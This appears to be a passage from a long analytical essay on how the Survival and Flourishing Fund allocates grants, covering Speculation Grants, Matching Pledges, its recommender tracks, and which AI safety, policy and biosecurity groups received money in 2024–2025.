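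An impact future settles within months, so it rewards a Speculator for predicting the next panel's opinion rather than for what the organisation eventually achieves. Its value also can't fall below zero. A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Effective Altruism Forum announcement of the programme pointed out that a Speculator who wants a larger budget might therefore fund a project that would do more harm than good on average, if it had, for example, a 10% chance of looking far better than all its rivals when the panel judges it. One outstanding grant could take most of the settlement money.

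Whether the gamble pays depends on how much more highly the recommenders value a success than a safe grant. Suppose Speculators make 20 grants of $50,000, 19 of them equally good and one a gamble with a 10% chance of success, and Tallinn returns the full $1 million. If the gamble fails, each of the other grants returns about $53,000. If it succeeds and the panel values it ten times as highly as each of the others, it returns about $345,000. Its average return is therefore about $34,000, less than the $50,000 a safe grant would bring. The gamble is the better bet only if the panel would value a success more than about 19 times as highly as a safe grant. The cautious scoring that Mowshowitz complained about therefore probably protects SFF here.

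### What happens to the early money

If an organisation has received a Speculation Grant of Y dollars and the round recommends Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y). The organisation therefore ends up with whichever amount is larger. These cases come from the 2025 round:

| Organisation | Speculation Grant | Recommendation | Further amount after the round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $205,000 | $1,133,000 | $928,000 | $1,133,000 |
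| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $0 | $433,911 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $235,000 |
| The Millennium Project | $15,950 | $15,950 | $0 | $15,950 |

Palisade, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, got some of its money earlier through the Speculation Grant, but its total didn't increase. The Center for AI Safety kept about $145,000 more than the recommenders would have given it.

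Seven of the 82 Speculation Grants exceeded the later recommendation, by a total of $0.59 million. All 82 came to about $7.7 million, so the recommenders seem to have agreed with most of what the Speculators had spent. But this list contains only organisations that the round recommended. An applicant that receives a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation keeps the early money. More than 200 applications passed the screening in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that round has 115 entries, so roughly 85 applications may have passed and then received nothing more. If each had received the minimum grant of $10,000, those grants would have totalled about $850,000.

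A Speculation Grant may also help an application in the round. Shapira, writing as a recommender, treats it as a signal that somebody knowledgeable found the project promising. The signal is fairly weak when nearly every application in the round has a Speculation Grant, though a recommender might take more notice of a $400,000 grant than a $10,000 one.

### Getting past the filter

In 2024 an application needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants to enter the round automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz credits this rule with greatly raising the average quality of the applications recommenders read. He could compare because he had judged the 2021 round, which didn't have the filter, and by 2024 he was a Speculator who could see some of the applications that didn't get through.

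His evidence is good for the applications that passed but weaker for the promising ones that didn't. Over 95% of evaluated applications had a Speculation Grant, but that doesn't mean much either, because recommenders don't have to look at the others. SFF could measure the filter's mistakes by giving the panel a random sample of rejected applications without identifying them. Even 20 would be informative, though at nine minutes each they would add about three hours to each recommender's work.

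The rule helps applicants nobody knows, because they need only one approval out of 40. If each Speculator who reads an application has an independent 2% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one likes it is 55% when all 40 read it, but 18% when only ten do. Attention is probably scarcer than money here, since $20 million would pay for 2,000 grants of $10,000.

The settlement formula also gives Speculators a reason to prefer organizations that recommenders already know. Even if a Speculator is convinced that an unknown group is excellent, the Speculator's budget recovers only if the next recommenders agree, and they have little time to investigate unfamiliar groups. Five of the nine recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators. SFF excludes a recommender's own curves when it settles that person's grants, which prevents the most blatant self-dealing but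 doesn't ensure that Speculators and recommenders think differently.

The 2026 theme rounds probably made this harder for some applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had no specialised Speculators for these rounds, so a climate or animal welfare group had to persuade a Speculator from the general pool before it could reach recommenders who knew its field. But SFF advised Speculators to keep the new themes in mind and let them move an application to the round where they thought it had the best chance.

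Applicants without a Speculation Grant can still enter the round if a recommender whitelists them. SFF's 2025 list shows no Speculation Grant for six recipients, which together received recommendations of about $1.4 million. The largest was $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program. Two others were the Center on Long-Term Risk and a team at Rethink Priorities, both well known in the field, so whitelisting doesn't mainly help outsiders. The university groups that the Fairness Track funded in 2024 are a better example of outsiders getting help.

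A newcomer's best chance is probably to apply early, which gives Speculators more time to notice the application and ask questions about it. Six of the 18 Speculators on SFF's public list also give an email address, so a newcomer can try to contact them directly.

### Matching Pledges and the boost they give

With a Matching Pledge, a funder promises to give a recipient a certain amount for every dollar the recipient raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Applicants who ask for one choose the matching rate, the amount of outside donations they hope to raise, a deadline, and a baseline amount they want as an ordinary grant.

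The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of the Beta Institute, which asks for a baseline of $35,000 and wants to raise $50,000 from others, matched at a rate of 2x. Its pledge can therefore be at most $100,000. If the round recommends $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant. At $100,000, the first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the other $65,000 is a pledge. At $250,000, the pledge is capped at $100,000 and the remaining $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

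The matching rate greatly affects how much an organization must raise from other donors to collect its full pledge. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, had a pledge of $696,000 at 0.25x, so it needed to raise $2,784,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation had a pledge of $270,000 at 3x and needed to raise only $90,000.

Applicants accept these conditions partly because the simulation favours those who do. SFF first runs it without matching and calculates how much the recommenders value each organisation's funding. It then recalculates that value to include the outside money it expects the pledge to bring in, and divides the second figure by the first to get the "leverage multiplier". SFF multiplies every recommender's curve for that organisation by this number and runs the simulation again.

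For example, an organisation's curve might fall in a straight line from 10 at the first dollar to zero at $200,000. In the first run it receives $50,000, and its next dollar is then worth 7.5. The area under the curve up to $50,000 is 437.5, counting money in thousands. If the whole $50,000 is a pledge at 1x and brings in another $50,000, the organisation has $100,000 and the area is 750. The multiplier is 750/437.5, or about 1.71.

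The table shows the effect of different rates. For simplicity, it assumes that the organisation claims everything, that all the outside money results from the pledge, and that the cut-off stays at 7.5 in the second run.

| Matching rate | Outside money needed to claim $50,000 | Multiplier | Recommendation after the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $0 | 1 | $50,000 |
| 3x | $17,000 | 1.27 | $82,000 |
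| 1x | $50,000 | 1.71 | $112,500 |
| 0.25x | $200,000 | 2.29 | $134,000 |

The real boost is probably smaller, because SFF allows for the chance that an organisation won't claim everything. The boost also shrinks if many applicants ask for pledges, since they compete with one another and the cut-off rises. An applicant who doesn't ask for a pledge is then worse off, even if the recommenders rate it as highly as before.

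This favours organisations that already know how to raise money over the hard-to-explain groups that Mowshowitz tried to help in 2024. Such a group can ask for a pledge at 4x, which needs little outside money, but then it gets only a small boost. SFF's calculation also does not subtract what the outside money would have done elsewhere. If a donor moves $50,000 from one good charity to another to take advantage of a match, the second charity's multiplier rises as though the money were new.

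### How much recipients claimed

The 2025 round included $8.83 million in Matching Pledges to 29 recipients. SFF had attached similar conditions to another $0.88 million awarded earlier as Speculation Grants, so about $9.7 million, or 28% of the recommended money, depended on outside donations. Most of Palisade's Speculation Grant seems to have carried these conditions, since SFF's later list shows only $10,000 of Palisade's money as an ordinary grant and $1,123,000 as a pledge.

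To claim the full $8.83 million, the recipients would have had to raise about $15.4 million from others. GovAI, FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure, which each chose a rate of 0.25x, accounted for $9.1 million of that.

The last deadline passed on September 30, 2026, but SFF's lists give the amounts pledged, not those paid. The recipients' own fundraising pages provide some of the missing information.

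The largest pledge, $1,607,000 at 1x, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which claimed all of it. This was about a sixth of the conditional money. MIRI was holding its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that donors gave about $1.8 million and the match brought the total to $3,409,437.

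AI Safety Camp had a matching pledge of $110,000 at 1x. In an appeal before its March 2026 deadline, it told donors that up to $50,000 of the match remained, so it had presumably raised about $60,000 by then. Lightcone needed $2.6 million in donations to collect its full $650,000 match. One Lightcone Infrastructure donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 in donations, which would not be enough by itself, but Lightcone may have received donations elsewhere.

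### New money or the same donors

A recipient that raises nothing gets nothing from an SFF matching pledge. Tallinn keeps any money that recipients don't claim and can spend it on something else. This makes the pledges more honest than the matches some charities advertise, in which the large donor would give the same amount anyway.

It is harder to tell whether the match leads other donors to give more. SFF's rules don't require that it does. A donation counts if it arrives between the announcement of the pledge and the deadline, even if the donor had promised it earlier or has never heard of the match. GovAI, for example, could have counted a large grant it was already expecting. Applicants may exclude a regular donor from the match to make it a better test of new fundraising, but this makes the matching money harder to claim.

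MIRI's campaign is the best available evidence that a matching pledge can persuade people to donate. It raised $514,853 before December 25 and another $1,287,584 by the end of the year, including $582,427 on the last day, when donations passed the $1,607,000 needed for the full match. MIRI says many donors gave to help close the gap. Of its roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, although the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money.

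But American charities often receive a rush of donations at the end of December, when the tax year closes. MIRI also had no recent fundraiser to compare with, and its leaders had just published a widely discussed book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The match probably increased donations to MIRI, but some of the additional money might otherwise have gone to other AI safety groups, since donors new to MIRI may already have been giving to the field.

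The match is worth most to a donor who thinks the recipient would use the money better than Tallinn's next choice would. A dollar given to MIRI moved a second dollar from Tallinn to MIRI, but Tallinn might well have given that dollar to another group working on the same problem. The pledge has a clearer effect on where money goes than on how much the field receives in total. SFF partly intends this, since one of the programme's goals is to let other donors influence how much a recipient gets.

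In 2026 the matching pledges on SFF's list came to about $9 million, roughly a seventh of what it expected to pay out, and all of them came from Tallinn. The largest was $1,426,000 for METR, which suits a matching pledge because it has other donors. Moskovitz's grants that year did not require matching donations. SFF doesn't match donations that come directly or indirectly from a funder of the round, so now that Moskovitz has joined, recipients can no longer use his money to claim Tallinn's.

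## What the published rounds show about AI safety priorities

SFF publishes the recipients and amounts from its grant rounds. Between 2021 and 2025, its funding shifted from groups that carried the effective altruism label or worked on humanity's long-term future in general toward AI policy, public warnings about AI and technical research on AI safety. Individual grant amounts are a less reliable guide than this shift to what anyone at SFF considers most important, because they depend heavily on who sat on the panel and who else was funding the recipient.

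### From too few good applicants to too many

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants of its own, received a grant in the first half of 2021. In the second round that year, openly effective altruist organisations received more than half of the $9.6 million. Good applications were scarce in 2021 but no longer scarce by 2024, and Mowshowitz reports that in 2025 many good applicants had funding needs that were growing beyond what SFF could give.

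In 2025 only one recipient, the Centre for Effective Altruism, still had effective altruism in its name. It received $117,000, about 0.3% of the total. That figure exaggerates the change, since several of the larger recipients grew out of the movement without taking its name, and Astral Codex Ten still calls SFF "EA-aligned".

The change in subject matter from 2024 to 2025 is easier to see. The recommendation for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans how people could eat after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, fell from $113,000 in 2024 to $30,000 in 2025. The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 in 2024 but isn't on the 2025 list. Its 2024 grant came entirely from the Freedom Track, and more than one recommender publicly disowned it.

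Organisations that pass money on to others or advise donors also dropped off the list. In 2024 the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund together got $1.14 million, or 6% of the round, and none is on the 2025 list. They may not have applied, but a donor also has less need for such intermediaries when more than a hundred decent projects apply directly.

The next table covers every organisation with a recommendation of more than $1 million in either year, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published figures for 2024 and 2025. It leaves out the smaller 2024 round on computer hardware.

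| Organisation | Main work | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying on AI in Washington | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and public statements on AI risk | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice to the British government on extreme risks | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
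| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and policy work on AI | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Public warnings and policy proposals | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue | $513,500 | $1,311,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
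| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy research | none listed | $1,022,000 |
| PIBBSS | Bringing researchers from other sciences into AI safety | none listed | $1,014,000 |
| All recipients | | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |

Recommendations for all three of the 2024 leaders fell by nearly half or more, even though the round was 80% larger. MIRI's recommendation was 30 times as large as the year before. These amounts probably don't measure the importance of each group's work, since the importance of MIRI's work is unlikely to have grown thirtyfold in a year.

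Eight recipients passed $1 million in 2025, compared with three in 2024, but the money was no more concentrated. The top eight received 33% of the 2025 round and 35% of the 2024 round. Grants grew overall, with the average expected payment per listed entry rising from about $250,000 in 2024 to about $400,000 in 2025 and about $550,000 in the 2026 Main Round.

About 35 of the 80 recipients in 2024 received grants again in 2025, when they got roughly 62% of the money. Those that did not return included all eight applicants that the Fairness Track had supported in 2024 without a Speculation Grant, several of which were university groups. Their grants gave academic work a strong presence on SFF's 2024 list that mostly disappeared in 2025.

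2023, the year before these rounds, is harder to compare with them because Lightspeed Grants supplied nearly a quarter of SFF's announced total. Lightspeed also recommended some organisations that already had a Speculation Grant. In those cases, SFF counts the money as recommended by Lightspeed but distributed by SFF or its sister company, so adding Lightspeed's recommendations to the money SFF distributed counts some dollars twice.

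### Subjects chosen in advance

In an ordinary round, Tallinn's priorities influence grants through recommenders, who are free to ignore them. SFF has also run rounds on a set subject. These give more direct evidence of what its funder and organisers want, because the subject was chosen before anyone applied.

The first was a 2024 round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce agreed rules. Such a chip might not work in a training run above a certain size, or might produce proof of what its owner had used it for. Two governments that distrusted each other could then check compliance with an agreement without inspecting each other's software. Tallinn includes the idea in his list of constructive efforts. The larger 2024 round accounted for $19.86 million of that year's announced total, which leaves about $4.1 million, or 17%, for the hardware round.

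That is a lot of money for one technical idea. In the larger round that year, only the combined grants for many different problems came to as much. It also suggests that Tallinn didn't expect an ordinary panel to find and fund enough of this work, though the field was so small that there may have been few applicants.

The 2026 theme rounds, by contrast, cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which had each received little from SFF in the preceding years. Astral Codex Ten described the recent rounds as devoted to making AI go well, through technical safety, policy, and the protection of freedom and fairness. Its author, who was about to help evaluate the 2026 applications, expected the Main Track to keep that focus while the new themes ran alongside it.

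SFF set aside $2–4 million for each of the three themes. Even the full $12 million would be less than a fifth of the $63.64 million it expects to pay out in the 2026 Main Round, so the themes widen the range of work SFF funds without changing where most of the money goes. They also mean the main panels don't have to compare a project on farmed fish with one on AI treaties, which few recommenders are equipped to do.

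SFF returned to the problem of checking up on AI developers in autumn 2026. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz highlights an SFF prize of $5–20 million for helping AI labs inspect each other. Even $5 million is more than double the largest recommendation of 2025. Together with the hardware round, the prize suggests a lasting interest in agreements that competitors can verify, which is less clear from the panels' grants alone.

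### Causes and kinds of work in 2025

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the outside count cited earlier, puts about 86% of the $34.33 million in AI and 7% in biosecurity. The biosecurity figure matches SFF's list, in which SecureDNA received $1.5 million, SecureBio $754,000 and Panoplia Laboratories, which develops antiviral drugs, $60,000. These grants total $2.31 million, or 6.7% of the round. In 2024, SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity received a total of $460,000, or 2.4% of that round, so biosecurity funding grew much faster than total funding.

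The AI share depends more on judgement. Metaculus runs a forecasting site with many questions about AI and many about other topics. The Simon Institute advises diplomats on long-term risks, and the Topos Institute develops mathematics that may help make AI systems safer. Counting all three as AI grants, rather than excluding them, raises the AI share by four percentage points, but no reasonable classification would reduce it to half. The grants most clearly outside AI and biosecurity are comparatively small, such as $667,000 for the fertility company Ovelle Bio and $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns against ageing and death.

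In a rough sort of the AI recipients by kind of work, groups that mainly try to influence governments, study policy or inform the public received about $18 million, a little over half of everything SFF recommended. Groups that mainly do technical safety research or train people for it received about $6 million. Some organisations could fit in either category. MIRI, for example, spent most of its history on mathematics but now mainly tries to persuade people that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. But moving one or two organisations between the categories wouldn't close the gap.

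Most of the largest recipients mainly address policymakers or the public. Five of them, the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, Palisade and the RAND centre, had $7.4 million between them. The AI Futures Project, which had the largest recommendation, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how companies might lose control of their AI systems. SFF also supported narrower efforts to hold AI companies to account, with $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which grades them on safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps whistleblowers.

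Four of the technical entries are for research led by one or two people: John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor and the Eisenstat Research Program. Together they received $1.28 million, more than a fifth of the technical total. Their work is mostly mathematical and aims to understand what goals, agents or concepts are, which might help people control AI systems very different from today's. Larger institutions often find such work hard to judge, and it is well suited to a process that lets one recommender act alone.

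This pattern fits Tallinn's stated priorities, but it doesn't prove that those priorities caused it. He helped choose recommenders who mostly shared his worry about extinction, and they might have allocated the money the same way if he had never listed his priorities.

### The growth of the Freedom Track

Almost all of the growth between 2024 and 2025 came from one small panel and, to a lesser extent, the Main Track.

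| Source | Recommenders each year | Estimate, 2024 | Recommended, 2024 | Estimate, 2025 | Recommended, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none given | $1.69 million | none given | $3.58 million |

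Recommendations rose by $15.3 million, and the three people on the Freedom Track accounted for $10.7 million, or 70%, of that increase. Their share of the round rose from 17% to 41%. The Fairness Track had the same number of people and the same estimate, but it directed about an eighth as much and was the only panel to finish below its estimate.

Judging by the labels on the applications, SFF does not seem to have come to care much more about freedom than about fairness. Applications flagged for fairness alone received $3.6 million from all sources, twice what the whole Fairness Track directed, while those flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million. Another $10.71 million went to applications flagged for both.

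The Freedom Track's largest grants also have little to do with its title. Shapira lists free speech, privacy and private property among the things the track should protect, but its four largest recommendations went to MIRI, PIBBSS, the RAND centre and the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group. These are AI safety organisations of the kind the Main Track might have chosen.

The Fairness Track's grants were closer to its subject. They included $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and $79,000 for ILINA, a Kenyan research programme. The largest, $318,000, nevertheless went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, an established institute that many recommenders outside the track would have known.

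Two explanations for the Freedom Track's growth seem more likely than a change of values. Tallinn may have trusted its members more, and so given them curves that let them direct more money. At least two of the three had also served in 2024, so he had seen a full round of their work. The members may also have thought more projects were worth funding, so that his curves for them fell more slowly. The track supported 71 of the 88 entries in 2025, compared with 21 for the Fairness Track and 60 for the Main Track, which had twice as many people as the Freedom Track.

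For 2026, SFF again estimated $2–4 million for each of the two specialised tracks, so it doesn't seem to have treated the result as a new balance between freedom and fairness. It estimated $10–20 million for the Main Track because, it explained, that track's grants should support freedom, fairness and many other values together.

### How much hung on a single panel

Each of the eight largest recipients of 2025 got nothing from the Fairness Track. The other sources contributed as follows.

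| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean Recommender | Share from the largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $144,000 | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $93,000 | 59% |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | 97% |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | 95% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 | 95% |
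| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $216,000 | 42% |
| RAND centre | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | 73% |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | 99% |

If the Freedom Track had not existed and nobody else had replaced its funding, PIBBSS would have received $12,000. Of the 88 entries, 46 got at least 90% of their recommendation from one panel, and these 46 account for 42% of the money.

Biosecurity depended just as heavily on the Main Track, which supplied $2.18 million of the $2.31 million, or about 94%. Biosecurity received 7% of the round overall, but its share was almost 15% on the Main Track, 1% on the Freedom Track, and zero on the Fairness Track. One or two recommenders with a strong interest in pandemics could account for nearly all of the biosecurity funding, and a different Main Track panel might have cut the share to almost nothing.

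Entries with wide support, by contrast, received middling grants. Only nine received money from all three tracks, and the largest of these grants was $919,000 to FAR AI. The others included METR, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters to cover AI. The nine grants totaled $4.3 million, an eighth of the round. These nine are a better starting point than the top eight for finding out which groups most recommenders think well of, although some of the contributions were tiny, such as the Fairness Track's $5,000 of the Civic AI Security Program's $600,000.

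A small grant may just mean that another panel had already funded the organization. MIRI is the most interesting case because the Main Track might have had a further reason to give it so little.

### Why the Main Track gave MIRI so little

SFF names MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, as recommenders. If SFF still applied its 2021 recusal rule, they could not give MIRI money from the Main Track. SFF does not explain any panel's figure, so any link between their jobs and the $46,000 is an inference.

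The recusal rule plausibly lowered MIRI's figure. If each of the six recommenders directed an equal share of the Main Track's $14.97 million, Bourgon and Soares had about $5 million between them. They presumably think MIRI's work is among the most important in the world, and without the rule they might have covered the whole $1.6 million. They had to direct that money elsewhere, so recusal may also have raised the figures for other groups, possibly including the AI Futures Project, whose warnings about AI resemble MIRI's.

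The remaining four recommenders could still have funded MIRI, but they hardly did. In 2024 the Main Track gave MIRI nothing, and none of the three members whose names SFF published that year worked there. Recusal therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low funding. MIRI may also have needed less money in 2024, since it held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

The meaning of the other four recommenders' small contribution to MIRI depends on the disputed payment rule. If recommenders take turns, the Freedom Track may simply have paid first, making further funding for MIRI less valuable on everyone else's curves. The four Main Track recommenders would then have contributed little even if they admired MIRI. If recommenders share the cost, anyone who valued the same part of MIRI's budget would have had to pay part of it, and a contribution of $46,000 would mean that the four saw better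 uses for nearly all their money.

In either case, recusal probably affected who paid for MIRI more than how much MIRI received. If Bourgon and Soares had been free to fund it, the Freedom Track could have paid less and spent the difference on its next choices. MIRI's total might have risen somewhat, but SFF's simulation of a larger budget suggests that the total was already close to the most the recommenders wanted to give.

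### Where the next dollars would have gone

After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran the simulation again with more money and published the results for other donors. One version added $5 million and kept Tallinn's curves for the recommenders. The other added $15 million, which was more than his curves covered, so the fund divided the last $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to his existing valuations of them. It listed an organisation only if it would get at least $100,000 or a tenth of its basic request.

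| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Extra with $5 million more | Extra with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through SecureBio, for its own work or SecureDNA | $2,254,000 for the two | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| An applicant paid through Manifold for Charity | none listed | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | none listed | $360,000 | $510,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
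| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |

The order is very different from the round's. The AI Futures Project, MIRI, Palisade and the RAND centre received 17% of the 2025 money but would get only 4% of the next $5 million. Two applicants missing from the published recommendations would get almost a fifth of that $5 million.

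We should expect this from the curves. Suppose one recommender considers three organisations with first-dollar values of 10, 5 and 4. Each has a last useful dollar of $400,000 and a curve that falls in a straight line. The earlier formula, c(1 − λ/v), gives these grants as more money lowers the cut-off λ.

| First-dollar value | Grant if the cut-off is 4 | Grant if the cut-off is 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
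| 10 | $240,000 | $280,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The organisation that had fallen just below the cut-off gets the largest share of the new money. The recommender's favourite gets the smallest, because it has already received most of what the recommender thinks it can use well. Lowering the cut-off by a small amount δ raises each funded organisation's grant by cδ/v, where c is its room for funding and v is the value of its first dollar, so organisations with more room for funding and a lower first-dollar value gain more.

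The second list is more useful to a donor with $100,000 to give after the round, because it shows what the recommenders would do with the next dollar. The large recommendations on the first list mostly show where money has already gone. But the second list is no better as a ranking of quality. Judged by its figures, the AI Futures Project would be one of the least deserving applicants, even though recommenders had just given it more than any other applicant.

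The two missing applicants also show that outsiders can't tell why an organisation received no recommendation. It may have been a weak candidate, or it may have been just below the cut-off with a nearly flat curve, so that a slightly larger budget would have paid for most of its request at once. A jump from nothing to $580,000 could also have occurred because Tallinn removed a grant in his final adjustments, or because SFF, which says that it may add some recommendations later, delayed an entry while it settled the details.

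The second simulation is less reliable than the first. Recommenders draw their curves most carefully around the amounts they expect to matter, and an extra $15 million was well beyond those. The simulation also splits the last $10 million proportionally, in place of a judgement Tallinn never made about how far to trust each recommender with so much more money.

### What other funders cover

The amounts also depend on what other funders give. Biosecurity's 7% could mean that recommenders consider engineered pandemics a minor problem compared with AI, but it could equally mean that they expect others to fund the field. In a message relayed by Astral Codex Ten, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said its biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, over 40 times what SFF recommended for the field in 2025. A recommender who thought biosecurity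 and AI policy equally urgent could sensibly put most of SFF's money into whichever had fewer other large funders.

The same applies to the gap between policy and technical work. AI companies employ many safety researchers and sometimes pay for outside research, but they have little reason to fund groups that want to restrict them. A foundation that worries about its reputation in Washington may also hesitate to support a campaign to halt AI development. For both reasons, SFF's panels would spend more on policy and public warnings than they would if they controlled all the money in the field.

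Matching Pledges add another distortion because they boost an applicant's curves. In 2025 the average recommendation was about $577,000 for the 29 recipients with a pledge and about $298,000 for the other 59. The boost can explain only part of that difference. Organisations with a professional fundraiser are more likely to ask for a pledge, and they are usually larger to begin with. Also, the first part of any recommendation is an ordinary grant, so small recipients often end up without a pledge even if they asked for one.

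Recommenders can't easily separate these considerations, even in their own minds. Mowshowitz complains that in 2026 they were trying to answer many questions at once, while one figure, the marginal value of a dollar, had to reflect many conflicting considerations. He doubts this can be avoided without making the process more complicated. A recommender may draw a low curve because they think the work is weak, another rich donor could fund it or the request is inflated, or because they suspect the group would do harm. The published amount then combines that recommender's reasons with everyone else's.

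The size of a grant can be a poor guide to what a recommender thinks of the organization. In 2024 Mowshowitz admired METR but wanted to give it only a little, since it had other donors. METR received $204,000 that year, including $2,000 from the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was one of three members. The same track gave the Topos Institute $213,000.

The $2,000 is small partly because the Main Track had already put in $166,000. A year later the Freedom Track gave METR $265,000, and METR's total rose to $548,000. If the recommenders had had another $15 million to spend in 2025, they would have given METR more of it than any other organisation. In 2026, when SFF had far more to spend, METR's Matching Pledge alone was $1,426,000. A curve with a long, low tail would produce roughly this sequence even if no recommender's opinion of METR's work had changed, because METR would receive little while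 money was scarce and a great deal once the cut-off fell.

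## What is published and what stays private

SFF publishes the grants from a round in some detail, but not the curves, the recommenders' notes or the funder's judgement of each recommender. Nobody outside the process can therefore check whether the curves for METR had a long, low tail.

### What an outsider can find

This inventory follows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for 2025.

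| Item | Does SFF publish it? |
|---|---|
| Recipients, receiving charities and amounts | Yes |
| Subtotals for each track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender | Yes, but not what each person directed |
| Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges | Yes, for recommended applicants |
| Names of recommenders | Only if they agree |
| Objections to a grant | As asterisks, without names or reasons |
| Recommenders' curves | No, though each may share their own |
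| The funder's curves for the recommenders | No |
| The funder's final adjustments | No |
| Written reasons | No |
| Declared conflicts of interest | No |
| Rejected applicants | No |
| The app's code | No |

The table of grants lists the purpose of all 88 grants as general support, sometimes adding the name of a project or researcher. For example, it shows that SecureDNA received $1.5 million but doesn't explain why.

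The number of rejected applicants is also hard to determine. In its reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) said that recommenders had about 120 proposals in 2025. If so, roughly 30 passed the first screening but received no recommendation. The announcement doesn't include the number that failed the screening.

Outsiders can't inspect the code of SFF's app, so they can't use it to check whether SFF's recommenders split a bill the way funders do in the small public demonstration included in the announcement of *Lightcone Commons*. SFF described the app in both its 2023 and 2025 announcements as "still being developed for broader use". In 2024 SFC advertised a salary of $250,000 to $350,000 for an engineer to improve and maintain it, according to SFF. SFF normally requires grant recipients to release their software under permissive licences, but it has been less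 open with the app.

A person who works on the S-process app described its screens in a comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a survey by a volunteer who has helped several projects raise money. The commenter couldn't share real data and hadn't yet made convincing fake data, but offered a draft explanation of the algorithm. Outsiders can evidently learn a fair amount if they know whom to ask.

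### Anonymous recommenders and their inputs

The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve recommenders in 2025, while two on the Main Track and one on the Freedom Track stayed anonymous. That was an improvement on 2024, when it could name only six of twelve, and on 2021, when three of six agreed to be named.

If the recommenders in each track directed equal shares of that track's money, the three anonymous recommenders in 2025 directed about $9.7 million, or 28% of the round. Outsiders can't check their recommendations for conflicts of interest because they don't know where these people work.

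Some recommenders give up their anonymity early, as Shapira and Scott Alexander did in 2026 while applications were still open. This probably brought in applicants who would otherwise have missed the round, but it also let everyone know which recommenders they could lobby.

Recommenders may publish the initial and final versions of their own curves and notes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks them to protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous and to respect applicants' privacy, but it allows them to share even when this might help someone reconstruct another person's inputs. For example, if the two named members of the Freedom Track, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, both published a curve of zero for an applicant that their track had funded, readers would know that the third member had liked it. SFF discourages people from trying to unmask a colleague in this way.

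Recommenders can also criticise SFF in public. A commenter on *SFF is very suboptimal* counted the essay's existence in SFF's favour because they had never seen a foundation's grantmaker write anything similar. However, another 2026 recommender reported in the same discussion that SFF had suggested they wait until it settled a final policy in September before writing about what concerned them most. Recommenders who hope to be invited again may well follow such a suggestion, even though it is not a ban.

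### What one row of the 2025 table tells us

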